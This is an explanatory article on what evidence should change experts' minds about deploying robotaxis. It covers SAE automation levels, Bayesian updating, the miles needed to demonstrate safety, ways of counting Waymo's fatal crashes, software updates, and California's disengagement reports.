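# What evidence changes experts' minds about deploying autonomous systems

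## Autonomous systems, their sceptics and what counts as changing one's mind

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts for long stretches without a person approving each step. The most familiar example is the robotaxi, a car that carries passengers within set areas and conditions with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo runs robotaxis in a growing number of American cities. A newer example is the AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on a computer.

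Engineers and safety researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether driverless cars are safe enough for public roads. In that time, companies and regulators have produced a great deal of evidence, including logs of test drivers taking control, crash counts, accident investigations and outside audits. Which of it should have changed a sceptic's mind depends on what that sceptic doubted, and people who say they doubt self-driving cars may doubt quite different things.

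### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the usual scale of driving automation. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 2 and 4 matter most for the dispute over robotaxis, and *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines both. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human driver remains fully responsible and must watch the road throughout. A Level 4 system is responsible for all the driving within a limited service area, where the car needs no human driver. At Level 3 the system drives but a person must take over on request, and Level 5 is Level 4 without the limits.

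A Level 4 car's operating domain is the set of places, speeds, weather conditions and tasks for which it has approval. Engineers usually call this the "operational design domain". Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of one feature designed for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. In practice, much of the domain is an area marked on a map. The *Waymo Operational Design Domain Map* from the CPUC, the California commission that oversees paid rides, shades the part of northern California that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added to Waymo's territory on 21 November 2025.

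SAE's levels describe who is supposed to do what, not how well they do it. A driver who stops watching the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver, and a Level 4 car that drives badly is still Level 4. As evidence, a spotless record for a Level 2 car covers the car together with an attentive human, so it doesn't show what the car would have done alone. The same is true of a Level 4 car tested with a safety driver, who watches the road and can take over.

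An AI agent is built around a language model, a system trained to predict and produce text, and uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on files, websites and programs. To fix a bug, for example, an agent may read the code, rewrite part of it, run the tests and try again if they fail. A person can approve every command before the agent runs it, much as a Level 2 driver watches the road, or hand over the whole task and check only the result. SAE wrote its levels for road vehicles, and they do not cover agents.

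### Four questions that sound like one

Experts asked whether robotaxis are "safe" may be answering any of these:

1. Does the system crash less often than people do, per mile?
2. Does it kill fewer people?
3. Is it ready to deploy, or to expand?
4. Is society better off with it?

Someone can say yes to one and no to another without any contradiction, and Waymo shows how.

The evidence on crashes is favourable, at least on ordinary streets. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, puts Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police 68% below the human benchmark, which is the rate for human drivers in the same areas and years. The data run from July 2021 to December 2024 and include no fatal crashes, but that is almost no help in deciding whether the cars kill fewer people. Human drivers also go a very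 long way between deaths, so a modest fleet could have none whether it was somewhat safer than people or somewhat more dangerous. The crash rate doesn't settle the question either, because a car might be very good at avoiding low-speed bumps and still do badly in the rare high-speed emergencies where people die.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether an autonomous vehicle is ready for public roads. Its regulations forbid a manufacturer to deploy one there until the department has approved a permit application. The department can also withdraw permission. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state as an "imminent hazard", after three of them drove into an active construction closure on US 101. Waymo answered that its recent encounters with construction zones on that road had involved no injuries or collisions, as the Associated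 Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

Both statements can be true. A crash count leaves out the times when a car missed road workers only because they were standing somewhere else. Teoh and colleagues also left freeways out of their comparison, because driverless Waymos did not use them in those years, so the good record on city streets was not evidence about freeway roadworks. Waymo continued to drive on surface streets.

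*AI vs. Human Drivers*, published by the security researcher Bruce Schneier in December 2025, presents two opposing arguments about whether driverless cars benefit society. More than 39,000 Americans had died in motor vehicle crashes the year before. A neurosurgeon writing in the *New York Times* called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" and compared them to a treatment that works so well that researchers end the trial early, because it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo. An author of a forthcoming book, *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, disagreed, arguing that regulators would surely have halted a drug trial that led to so many deaths and injuries, and that a drug company could not excuse itself by pointing out that people die of cancer anyway.

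Readers of Schneier's blog objected that drug trials do tolerate deaths, and that the test is whether more people die with the treatment than without it. The correction to the analogy is fair, but it doesn't answer the book author's complaint about oversight. The surgeon is counting lives, but crash rates can't settle the author's question of under what rules a company may test on the public.

Even on the surgeon's terms, a per-mile rate can overstate the gain. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from state data that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. If cars crash 68% less per mile but drive nearly two miles for every mile with a passenger, the reduction per passenger-carrying mile is only about 39%. The two figures come from different years and partly different roads, so this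 result is only an illustration. A transport planner and a safety engineer could accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether a city should want more robotaxis.

### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should shift a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% belief is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), is then a single multiplication:

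new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's robotaxis crash less often than human drivers. An outside team then publishes a comparison that favours the robotaxis. She judges that such a result had a 50% chance of appearing if the robotaxis do crash less often and a 10% chance if they don't, so the likelihood ratio is 5. Multiplying her odds by 5 takes them from 1:4 to 5:4, which is a probability of about 56%.

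Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose there are 100 companies, and she would have given each the same 20% chance of having safer cars. Twenty of them do, and 10 of those 20 get the favourable result. Of the other 80, 8 also get it. So 10 of the 18 companies with a favourable result have safer cars, which is again 56%. The result has raised her estimate a long way from 20%, but it is still close to even odds.

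Another independent study of equal strength would bring her odds to 25 to 4, or 86%. Two papers based on the same company's mileage are not independent, so multiplying both ratios would count the same miles twice.

Much of the disagreement is about the likelihood ratio. A more suspicious colleague might think the favourable comparison had a 40% chance of appearing even if the cars were no better than people, since companies choose what data to release. For him the ratio is 50 to 40, or 1.25, and the same paper raises his estimate from 20% to 24%. He has taken the evidence into account, but his estimate rises only slightly because he thinks the comparison was almost as likely to appear if the cars were no better.

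Evidence that is equally likely whether or not a system is safe should not change anyone's mind. A smooth five-mile demonstration ride comes close to this. A car that crashes once in a million miles will almost always complete the ride, but a car that crashes once in ten thousand miles will also complete it 1,999 times in 2,000. The likelihood ratio is about 1.0005, so someone who was 20% confident that the car was the safer one should become 20.01% confident. A crash on that ride is a hundred times more likely with the more dangerous car, so it would reduce the 20% to about a quarter of one percent. A short demonstration can therefore greatly weaken a claim of safety, but it can barely strengthen one.

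The viral video is the sceptics' version of the demonstration ride. According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo gave about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September 2026. At that volume, somebody will film a blunder most weeks, whether the cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers. The rate of such blunders per mile is therefore informative, but the fact that one happened is not.

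People can also agree on the likelihood ratio and still disagree about the conclusion because they started with different probabilities. The same factor of 5 that takes the engineer from 20% to 56% takes someone who began at 50% to 83%, and someone who began at 5% to only 21%. All three have updated correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that once people agree on how strongly the claim predicts the data, any remaining dispute comes from their prior beliefs.

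People who agree on how likely a system is to be safer may still disagree about deploying it. Deployment makes sense when the probability that the system is safer, multiplied by the good it would then do, exceeds the probability that it is not, multiplied by the harm. If a wrong deployment is exactly as bad as a wrong delay, the threshold is 50%, and a regulator who is 56% confident that the system is safer should deploy it. If a wrong deployment is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and the same regulator should wait. The neurosurgeon gives great weight to the harm of delay because people die on the roads every day. Someone who minds a death caused by a company's software more than one caused by a tired driver will give more weight to the harm of a wrong deployment. More crash data will not lead these two to agree on deployment unless it is strong enough to meet the higher threshold.

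### Belief, threshold and definition

The evidence may have persuaded a former doubter who comes out in favour of robotaxis, raising their belief from 20% to 56%, or to 95%. But they may also believe just what they believed before and have lowered the threshold at which they are willing to act. Schneier expects that, with more experience, people will stop treating deaths caused by computer drivers so differently from deaths caused by human drivers. That is a forecast about thresholds, and it could come true without anyone learning that the cars had improved.

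Regulators write down some of their thresholds. According to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, new California rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for an ordinary car. They also require a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. By Hubbard's count, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state in three months, so its fleet covers 50,000 miles in a little over three hours. That is too few miles to show whether a car crashes less often than people do. The figure is an entry requirement, and the DMV could double it without learning anything new about the cars.

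People can also change their definition of success, which is the hardest change to spot because they often keep using the same words. "Self-driving" may mean a car that goes anywhere a person could drive it (Level 5) or one that needs no driver inside a mapped area (Level 4). An enthusiast who promised Level 5 and now points to Level 4 as success has changed the definition. A sceptic who said no company would ever carry the public without a driver, and who now says the real test is driving in snow, has changed it too.

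The definition of a reportable crash has also changed. According to Teoh and colleagues, federal rules at first required companies to report any physical contact, however trivial, but in June 2025 NHTSA moved the threshold closer to that of an ordinary police report. They judged that only 22% of the earlier crash reports described something a reasonable person might have reported to the police. A drop in reported crashes after the change could therefore be mostly due to the new reporting rules.

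Telling these changes apart requires dated, specific statements. A sceptic who wrote down a claim, a probability and a threshold for action in 2016 can compare each with what they think in 2026, which isn't possible if they said only that the technology was not ready.

### From test reports to robotaxi service

Teoh and colleagues supply most of the dates before 2025.

- 2014: California began to require crash reports from companies testing on its public roads.
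- 2018: an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian.
- 2020: Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix.
- 2021: NHTSA began to require crash reports nationwide.
- 2022: Waymo added San Francisco, and Los Angeles a year later.
- 2023: a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and the company lost its California permits for driverless testing and deployment, as the California State Assembly records.
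- November 2025: Waymo, then in five cities by CBS News' count, began to offer the public freeway rides.
- June 2026: Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars under recall and off the freeways after 13 construction-zone incidents, according to Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.
- July 2026: Waymo began returning to the freeways.
- September 2026: Waymo gave a record 1.5 million driverless rides in California in one month, by Hubbard's figures.
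- November 2026: Waymo was operating in 15 US cities and could no longer use California's freeways without a driver, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

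## How many miles without a death would prove safety

American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so a modest fleet's record without a death proves little about its safety. The number of miles needed can be calculated once someone chooses how sure they want to be, and much expert caution about robotaxis is based on that calculation.

### The arithmetic of zero deaths

Suppose a fleet kills people at a true rate of r per mile, and every mile carries the same small risk. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is then e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. Now suppose that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting through those n miles cleanly. A clean record is then fairly good evidence that the fleet is not that deadly, and statisticians say that it shows this with 95% confidence. Setting the chance of a clean record equal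 to 1 − C, where C is the confidence level, and solving for n gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. The fleet must therefore drive about three times as far as people drive between deaths.

In *Driving to safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this formula to the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's whole fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

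The probability that the cars are safer than people depends partly on what one believed before seeing the evidence, so "95% confidence" does not mean that this probability is 95%. If the cars are either as deadly as human drivers or half as deadly, then 275 million miles without a death are about 4.5 times more likely with the safer cars. The engineer who began with a 20% belief that the cars were safer should end up at about 53%.

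The 275 million miles are also a minimum, because the formula assumes that nobody dies. Once deaths occur, the death rate has to be estimated, and the precision of the estimate depends on the number of deaths. Estimating it to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If a fleet really is 20% safer than human drivers, about 5 billion miles give an even chance of showing it. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the hundred cars. If the fleet is only 5% safer, the same chance takes 215 billion miles.

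Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot schemes, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

The mileage figures still hold, but driving that many miles now takes less time because the fleets have grown. Waymo reported 170.7 million rider-only miles (miles with nobody in the driver's seat) through the end of 2025 in the five areas on its safety dashboard, and put the total at 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles take about 16 months.

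A calculation by Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon and one of the best-known sceptics of the industry's safety claims, has also become outdated. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, he calculated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to match the average American driver. He assumed 300 million miles and a fleet giving 50,000 rides a week. The fleet now covers 300 million miles in about a year and a half.

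### An older limit, from aircraft software

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described the same problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, for which a common target is one failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

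Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, but this too needs far more testing than anyone could do. The second is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote, on the theory that they will rarely all fail at once. But no feasible experiment can show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

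Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, partly using Bayes' theorem. Someone who considers every failure rate equally plausible at the start, and then watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and about one chance in a thousand of surviving a million. Anyone much more confident than that must be relying on something other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining tests with other evidence would help, but not enough to reach the most extreme reliability targets.

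Matching the human death rate on roads is easier to demonstrate than meeting the aviation target. At 25 miles per hour, the human rate is about 270 deaths per billion hours, far above that target. Thousands of robotaxis can also run the same software at once, so the hours add up faster. A demonstration that was infeasible for aircraft software before its first flight is therefore possible for robotaxis, though slow. However, most of the miles come after deployment, with the public on the road.

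### Two deaths and three answers

By September 2025, Waymo had driven 127 million rider-only miles and had been in two fatal crashes. In San Francisco that January, a speeding car hit a line of traffic at a red light, killing a passenger in another car. Shaban, reporting for NBC, called it the first fatal American collision involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo told NBC Bay Area that its car was empty and stationary. In Tempe in September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then hit and killed him and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).

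People argued publicly about these two crashes in January 2026. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quoted Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, who divided miles driven by deaths. That gives one death per 63.5 million miles for Waymo and one per 80 million for American drivers, so Waymo's death rate is 26% higher. Raifman called this calculation "the most accurate measure of safety that we have", though he agreed that Waymo had driven too few miles for a clear conclusion.

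Kelsey Piper objected, in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, that the two numbers measure different things. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, there has been one death in 200,000 miles, but each car has been in a fatal crash after only 100,000. The 80 million figure is miles per death, while the 63.5 million figure is miles per involvement in a fatal crash, because Waymo's total leaves out the miles of the other vehicles in its crashes. Piper calculated that human drivers go about 56 million miles per involvement in a fatal crash, which makes Waymo slightly better.

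Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash. The Tempe crash had three vehicles and the San Francisco one seven, so Waymo's share is a third of one death plus a seventh of another, or just under 0.5 deaths. On this count Waymo had driven about 267 million miles per death, more than three times as far as human drivers do.

Piper's correction is right, and it invalidates Raifman's division. Koopman's fractional count is also legitimate, since the shares add up to the true number of deaths when every vehicle is included. But it makes Waymo look better here by chance. By Piper's figures, a typical involvement in a fatal crash corresponds to about 0.7 of a death, so two should come to about 1.4. Waymo's two come to 0.48 only because both crashes happened to involve several vehicles. Waymo itself argues against fractional counts because they give more weight to crashes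 with fewer vehicles, and it uses involvements instead.

Excluding both crashes because Waymo caused neither would require adjusting the human figure too, since it includes many drivers who were hit while stopped at red lights. Suppose people cause one death per 80 million miles. A fleet that caused deaths at that rate would have had about a 20% chance of causing none in 127 million miles, and about a 3% chance in 271 million. The second result would just pass the usual 95% test, but the 80 million figure includes deaths that no driver caused, so the real chance is higher than 3%.

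### The same sums with newer figures

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its dashboard lists 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which leaves about three. The fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe are presumably two of these, so Waymo had two fatal crashes to June 2026, or three if the remaining one also killed somebody. Police reports that Waymo could not obtain in time might raise the count.

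With two fatal crashes, the three methods give these distances, in millions of miles per death or per involvement:

| Method | Human drivers | Waymo, September 2025 | Waymo, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raifman: Waymo's fatal crashes against all deaths | 80 | 63.5 | 136 |
| Piper: involvements on both sides | 56 | 63.5 | 136 |
| Koopman: shares of each death | 80 | 267 | 570 |

Even Raifman's division now favours Waymo, and the only change was another 144 million miles. Because its result could reverse in nine months without any new event, the method provided little evidence to begin with.

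A Poisson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. It excludes rates so low that two or more crashes would have been surprising, and rates so high that two or fewer would have been. For a count of two, the 95% interval is 0.24 to 7.2 expected crashes. That works out to 0.2 to 5.7 involvements per 100 million miles over 127 million miles, and 0.1 to 2.7 over 271.3 million. Both ranges include the human figure of 1.8. If there were three fatal crashes, the range over 271.3 million miles is 0.2 to 3.2.

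Human drivers would have been in about 4.8 fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate would have had a 14% chance of two or fewer. A fleet half as deadly would be 2.8 times as likely as a human-level fleet to have exactly two, so that count would raise the engineer's probability that the fleet is half as deadly from 20% to 41%. If the true count is three, the ratio is only 1.4 and her probability rises to 26%.

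Koopman's count is made up of fractions rather than whole events, so no ordinary Poisson interval fits it. His total is still sensitive to a single death. If a Waymo hit and killed one pedestrian with no other vehicle involved, it would rise from 0.48 to 1.48.

Another death followed in August 2026, when an SUV in Dallas hit a man crossing the street and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo that had slowed to about 5 miles per hour (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*). He died in hospital (FOX 4, *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*). This crash can't simply be added to the June figures, because it happened later and Dallas is not among the five areas whose miles Waymo lists. If the total had reached about 300 million miles by then, a figure I roughly extrapolated, three fatal crashes would give a rate of 1.0 per 100 million miles,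 with a range of 0.2 to 2.9.

By Piper's measure, a fleet with three fatal crashes needs about 434 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it is safer than human drivers. At its recent pace, Waymo could reach that total in the spring of 2027 if it has no more fatal crashes. But even a fleet half as deadly as human drivers would be expected to have one or two more by then, and each would increase the number of miles needed.

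The Poisson formula also assumes that crashes happen independently, which is harder to defend as the fleet becomes denser. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 in which a car hit a stopped Waymo at speed and pushed it into a second Waymo, so that one crash produced two involvements.

The two sides disagree less about deaths than their headlines suggest. Piper wrote that the fatality data are too sparse to show that Waymo is safer, and Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, told Zipper the same. The Argument bases its case on serious injuries and airbag deployments, which are far more common than deaths.

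### Does a software update restart the count?

All of these calculations rest on the constant-rate assumption, which is that the system will go on failing as often as it did while the data were gathered. But Waymo frequently changes its software. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport-technology centre, told Zipper that he doubted whether it made sense to compare a record spanning versions 1.0 to 3.0 with that of human drivers. Koopman said that bad software could turn the car into a "death machine" by next Tuesday, and that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* raises the same concern about new equipment and new service areas.

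Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that recent miles outnumber old ones, that splitting the data by release would leave too little in each part, and that insurance researchers routinely pool data on different manufacturers' automatic brakes to see whether the technology works. It assesses the safety of each new release separately, by testing it before launch.

Pooling miles from different software versions is a fine way to compare Waymo's fatal crashes so far with the number human drivers would have had, even if the rate changed every week. But Koopman and Liu are asking about the next 100 million miles, and the pooled average is relevant to those only if the new software resembles the old.

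Suppose the count did restart with each major update, and that one came every three months. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter. With no deaths in that time, the data would show only that the new version kills fewer than 6 people per 100 million miles, roughly five times the current human rate. The next update would restart the count, so the evidence would never improve. To show that a version is no deadlier than human drivers before the software changed again, Waymo would need a fleet more than four times as large. At the current mileage, then, death counts can't justify deploying a car whose software changes this often, and anyone who accepts a strict reset has to look for other evidence or give up on the question.

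A middle way is to ask how often updates have made the cars worse. Injury crashes, which are more common than fatal ones, can help answer that. Subtracting Waymo's December 2025 totals from those of June 2026 leaves about 100 million recent miles, with roughly 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, the same reduction as in the earlier miles. The match is approximate because Waymo may have revised its benchmarks in between, but it is what one would expect if updates had not changed the overall rate much.

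A stable injury rate can hide a new defect. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because the cars were driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's robotics centre, suggested a flawed update might be responsible, and Waymo declined to address that directly, according to Zipper. Such a fault could kill a child long before it showed up in the injury rate.

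The zero-event formula works for updates as well as for miles. Thirty major updates in a row without a serious new defect would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in ten updates introduces such a defect. Showing that fewer than one in a hundred does would take 300. Few products have such a record, so a company that wants to count miles driven before an update needs to show what each update changed. Replacing the software that recognises pedestrians puts much of the old record in doubt, but a new map of one neighbourhood affects little of it. The company could also run the new version on part of the fleet, compare it with the old version on the same streets, and combine the mileage record with engineering evidence about the design.

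### Two billion miles, or a more common event

Koopman has estimated that clear comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers will become possible at around 2 billion miles, a figure Zipper reports without a derivation. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, which is Koopman's benchmark, 300 million miles are enough to show that a fleet is safer only if nobody dies. Over 2 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 20 deaths, and a fleet could have as many as 12 and still prove safer with 95% confidence. By RAND's formula, 2 billion miles would give about an 80% chance of confirming a death rate 40% below the human one.

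The estimate therefore suits a fleet that is much safer than human drivers but not perfect. It is too low for a fleet that is only slightly safer and too high for one that hardly ever kills anyone. Waymo's five listed areas would reach 2 billion miles around the end of 2034 if they kept up their early 2026 pace. Updates would still be a problem, because the software at the end would have little in common with the software at the start.

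Counting something more common than deaths shortens the wait. The miles in the formula are inversely proportional to the rate, so an event 70 times as common needs one seventieth of the distance. Kalra and Paddock did the sums for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes, always at 95% confidence:

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
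| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo now drives 1.6 million miles in about three days, so even someone who restarts the mileage count at every software update could learn a lot about ordinary crashes within a few months.

Within days of the RAND report, Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard published *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016), in which he proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. He argued that about a million miles would then be enough, and that a hundred cars could cover that in a year. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags keep most crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars would still have them.

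His shortcut works if a robotaxi crash is about as likely to kill someone as a human driver's crash. Liu suspects that robotaxi crashes may be deadlier, because passengers who trust the car will not wear seat belts. Koopman points out that robotaxis drive many miles empty, which makes an occupant's death less likely.

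## Disengagement reports and remote assistance

Safety drivers take over from test cars far more often than test cars crash, so counting takeovers produces a usable number within months. California required companies to report these disengagements from 2014, and for years the reports were the only standard measure of the technology available to the American public. The state dropped them in April 2026. The count was meant to show how much a car still needed human help, but it also depended on how the safety drivers behaved and which takeovers their employers chose to count.

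### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered disengagements in which the technology detected a failure or safety required the test driver to "take immediate manual control". Each company with a testing permit filed a yearly report listing the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode every month. For each disengagement, the report also gave the type of road, who or what had started the disengagement, and the cause in plain language.

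Companies decided for themselves which takeovers were needed for safety. A driver who grabs the wheel when the car hesitates at a junction may have prevented a crash or may just have been impatient. Google reported 69 takeovers by its drivers up to November 2015, according to Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*. It replayed them in a simulator and found that 13 would have ended in a collision if the driver had not taken over. It classed the other 56 as safety-critical for reasons such as misreading traffic lights or failing to yield to pedestrians. Google could have argued that only the 13 counted, which would have raised the average distance between driver takeovers from about 6,000 miles to about 33,000 with no change to the cars.

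Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving project, wrote in *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) that it set its disengagement thresholds "conservatively", but outsiders had no way to check this. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) uses "disengagement" for any event that switches the automation off, and notes in a footnote that California's definition is narrower. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched crash reports to disengagement reports and found that companies had left some disengagements recorded in the crash reports out of their disengagement reports.

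### The league table

Dividing a company's miles by its disengagements gives one number, and journalists and bloggers ranked companies by it every winter. In the first reports, Google's cars went about 1,200 miles per disengagement and Mercedes-Benz's about one. The Robot Report listed the figures for 2017 and 2018, Claims Journal (2020) those for 2019, and Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, those for 2020:

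| Reporting year | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise, miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,596 | 1,254 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 |

Testing also grew. Dixit and colleagues counted 460,097 autonomous miles in the first reports, 92% of them Google's. The total for 2019 was nearly 2.9 million. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (20 February 2026) reports more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025. Nearly half of those, 4.192 million, were covered with no driver aboard, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

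By then the reports left out most of the driving that people cared about. They excluded simulation, private roads and testing in other states, and a company with a deployment permit did not have to report disengagements in its commercial service. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, or about 22 million a year, according to the State Assembly.

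### How the number can improve when the car doesn't

Suppose a company tests for 100,000 miles, half in the city and half on freeways. Its drivers take over once per 1,000 city miles and once per 10,000 freeway miles, which makes 55 disengagements. The company then keeps exactly the same software and changes one other thing:

| What the company changes | Miles reported | Disengagements reported | Miles per disengagement |
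|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 55 | 1,818 |
| It does 90% of its driving on freeways | 100,000 | 19 | 5,263 |
| Drivers wait to see if the car recovers, and 30 times it does | 100,000 | 25 | 4,000 |
| It reports only the 11 takeovers that a simulator says prevented a collision | 100,000 | 11 | 9,091 |
| It moves city testing to another state | 50,000 | 5 | 10,000 |

Each change at least doubles the score. Waiting longer actually makes the testing more dangerous, because sooner or later the car won't recover.

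People in the industry described all of these pressures. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief technology officer, complained that the metric was pushing companies to test and give demonstrations in easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Claims Journal reported that Arizona and Florida had become testing hubs partly because they had no disclosure rules. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the rate may also fall without anyone intending it, simply because drivers come to trust a car whose software has not changed and wait longer to take over.

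The same arithmetic gives cautious companies worse scores. Suppose two companies have identical cars that make 10 dangerous mistakes and 190 harmless hesitations per 100,000 miles. The careful company's drivers take over every time, so it scores 500 miles per disengagement. The other company's drivers take over only when the danger is obvious, so it scores 10,000. Suppose also that the careful drivers react too late to prevent a crash after one dangerous mistake in a hundred, and the other drivers after one in ten. The careful company then has a tenth as many crashes, even though its score is 20 times worse.

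Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, told the Detroit News that a low score may only mean that the operator is less willing to wait and see whether the car recovers. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project before heading the self-driving company Aurora, worried about drivers who avoid switching on the automation at tricky moments because they feel pressure to protect the score. That hides the problem and deprives engineers of a difficult case to learn from.

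An improving score should have moved a doubter only a little. Suppose the engineer who sees a 20% chance that a company's cars crash less often than people thinks its score had a 90% chance of doubling if they do, and a 60% chance if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so her belief rises to 27%. A very low score is much more informative. Apple's cars went about one mile per disengagement in 2018. Drivers who took over too readily might explain part of that, but it is hard to imagine a car ready to drive alone scoring so low.

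### Do disengagements track crashes?

Dixit and colleagues found that the companies' monthly crashes rose with their autonomous miles, with a correlation of 0.73. The correlation between the running totals was 0.98, but two totals that can only go up will nearly always correlate. The data included only ten crashes, and nine were Google's because it did most of the driving. Google also had the lowest disengagement rate, so ranking the companies by crash count would have given a very different order from ranking them by disengagement rate.

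They also found that months with more automatic disengagements per mile had more manual ones, and they suggested that drivers who see the system fail stop trusting it. That explanation may be right, but only Google and Mercedes-Benz reported both kinds, and Mercedes-Benz's overall rate was hundreds of times higher than Google's, so the pattern may largely reflect the difference between the two companies.

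*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, a later study with more data, used disengagement reports from 2015 to 2019 to examine 41 disengagements that occurred in crashes. Drivers had started 19 of them as a precaution, and 16 were reactions to a reckless road user nearby. None came from a fault in the car's perception, hardware or software, although system failures were the most common cause in the early disengagement reports. Most disengagements therefore came from events unlike the ones that preceded crashes. This doesn't show that system faults are harmless, because the 41 cases exclude any fault where a takeover prevented a crash.

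The ratio of disengagements to crashes also varies widely between studies. An early study found one crash per 178 disengagements, according to *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* reports that Boggs and colleagues later used data on 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes, which is one crash per 1,289 disengagements. Many of the crashes involved no disengagement, so neither ratio is the chance that a disengagement leads to a crash.

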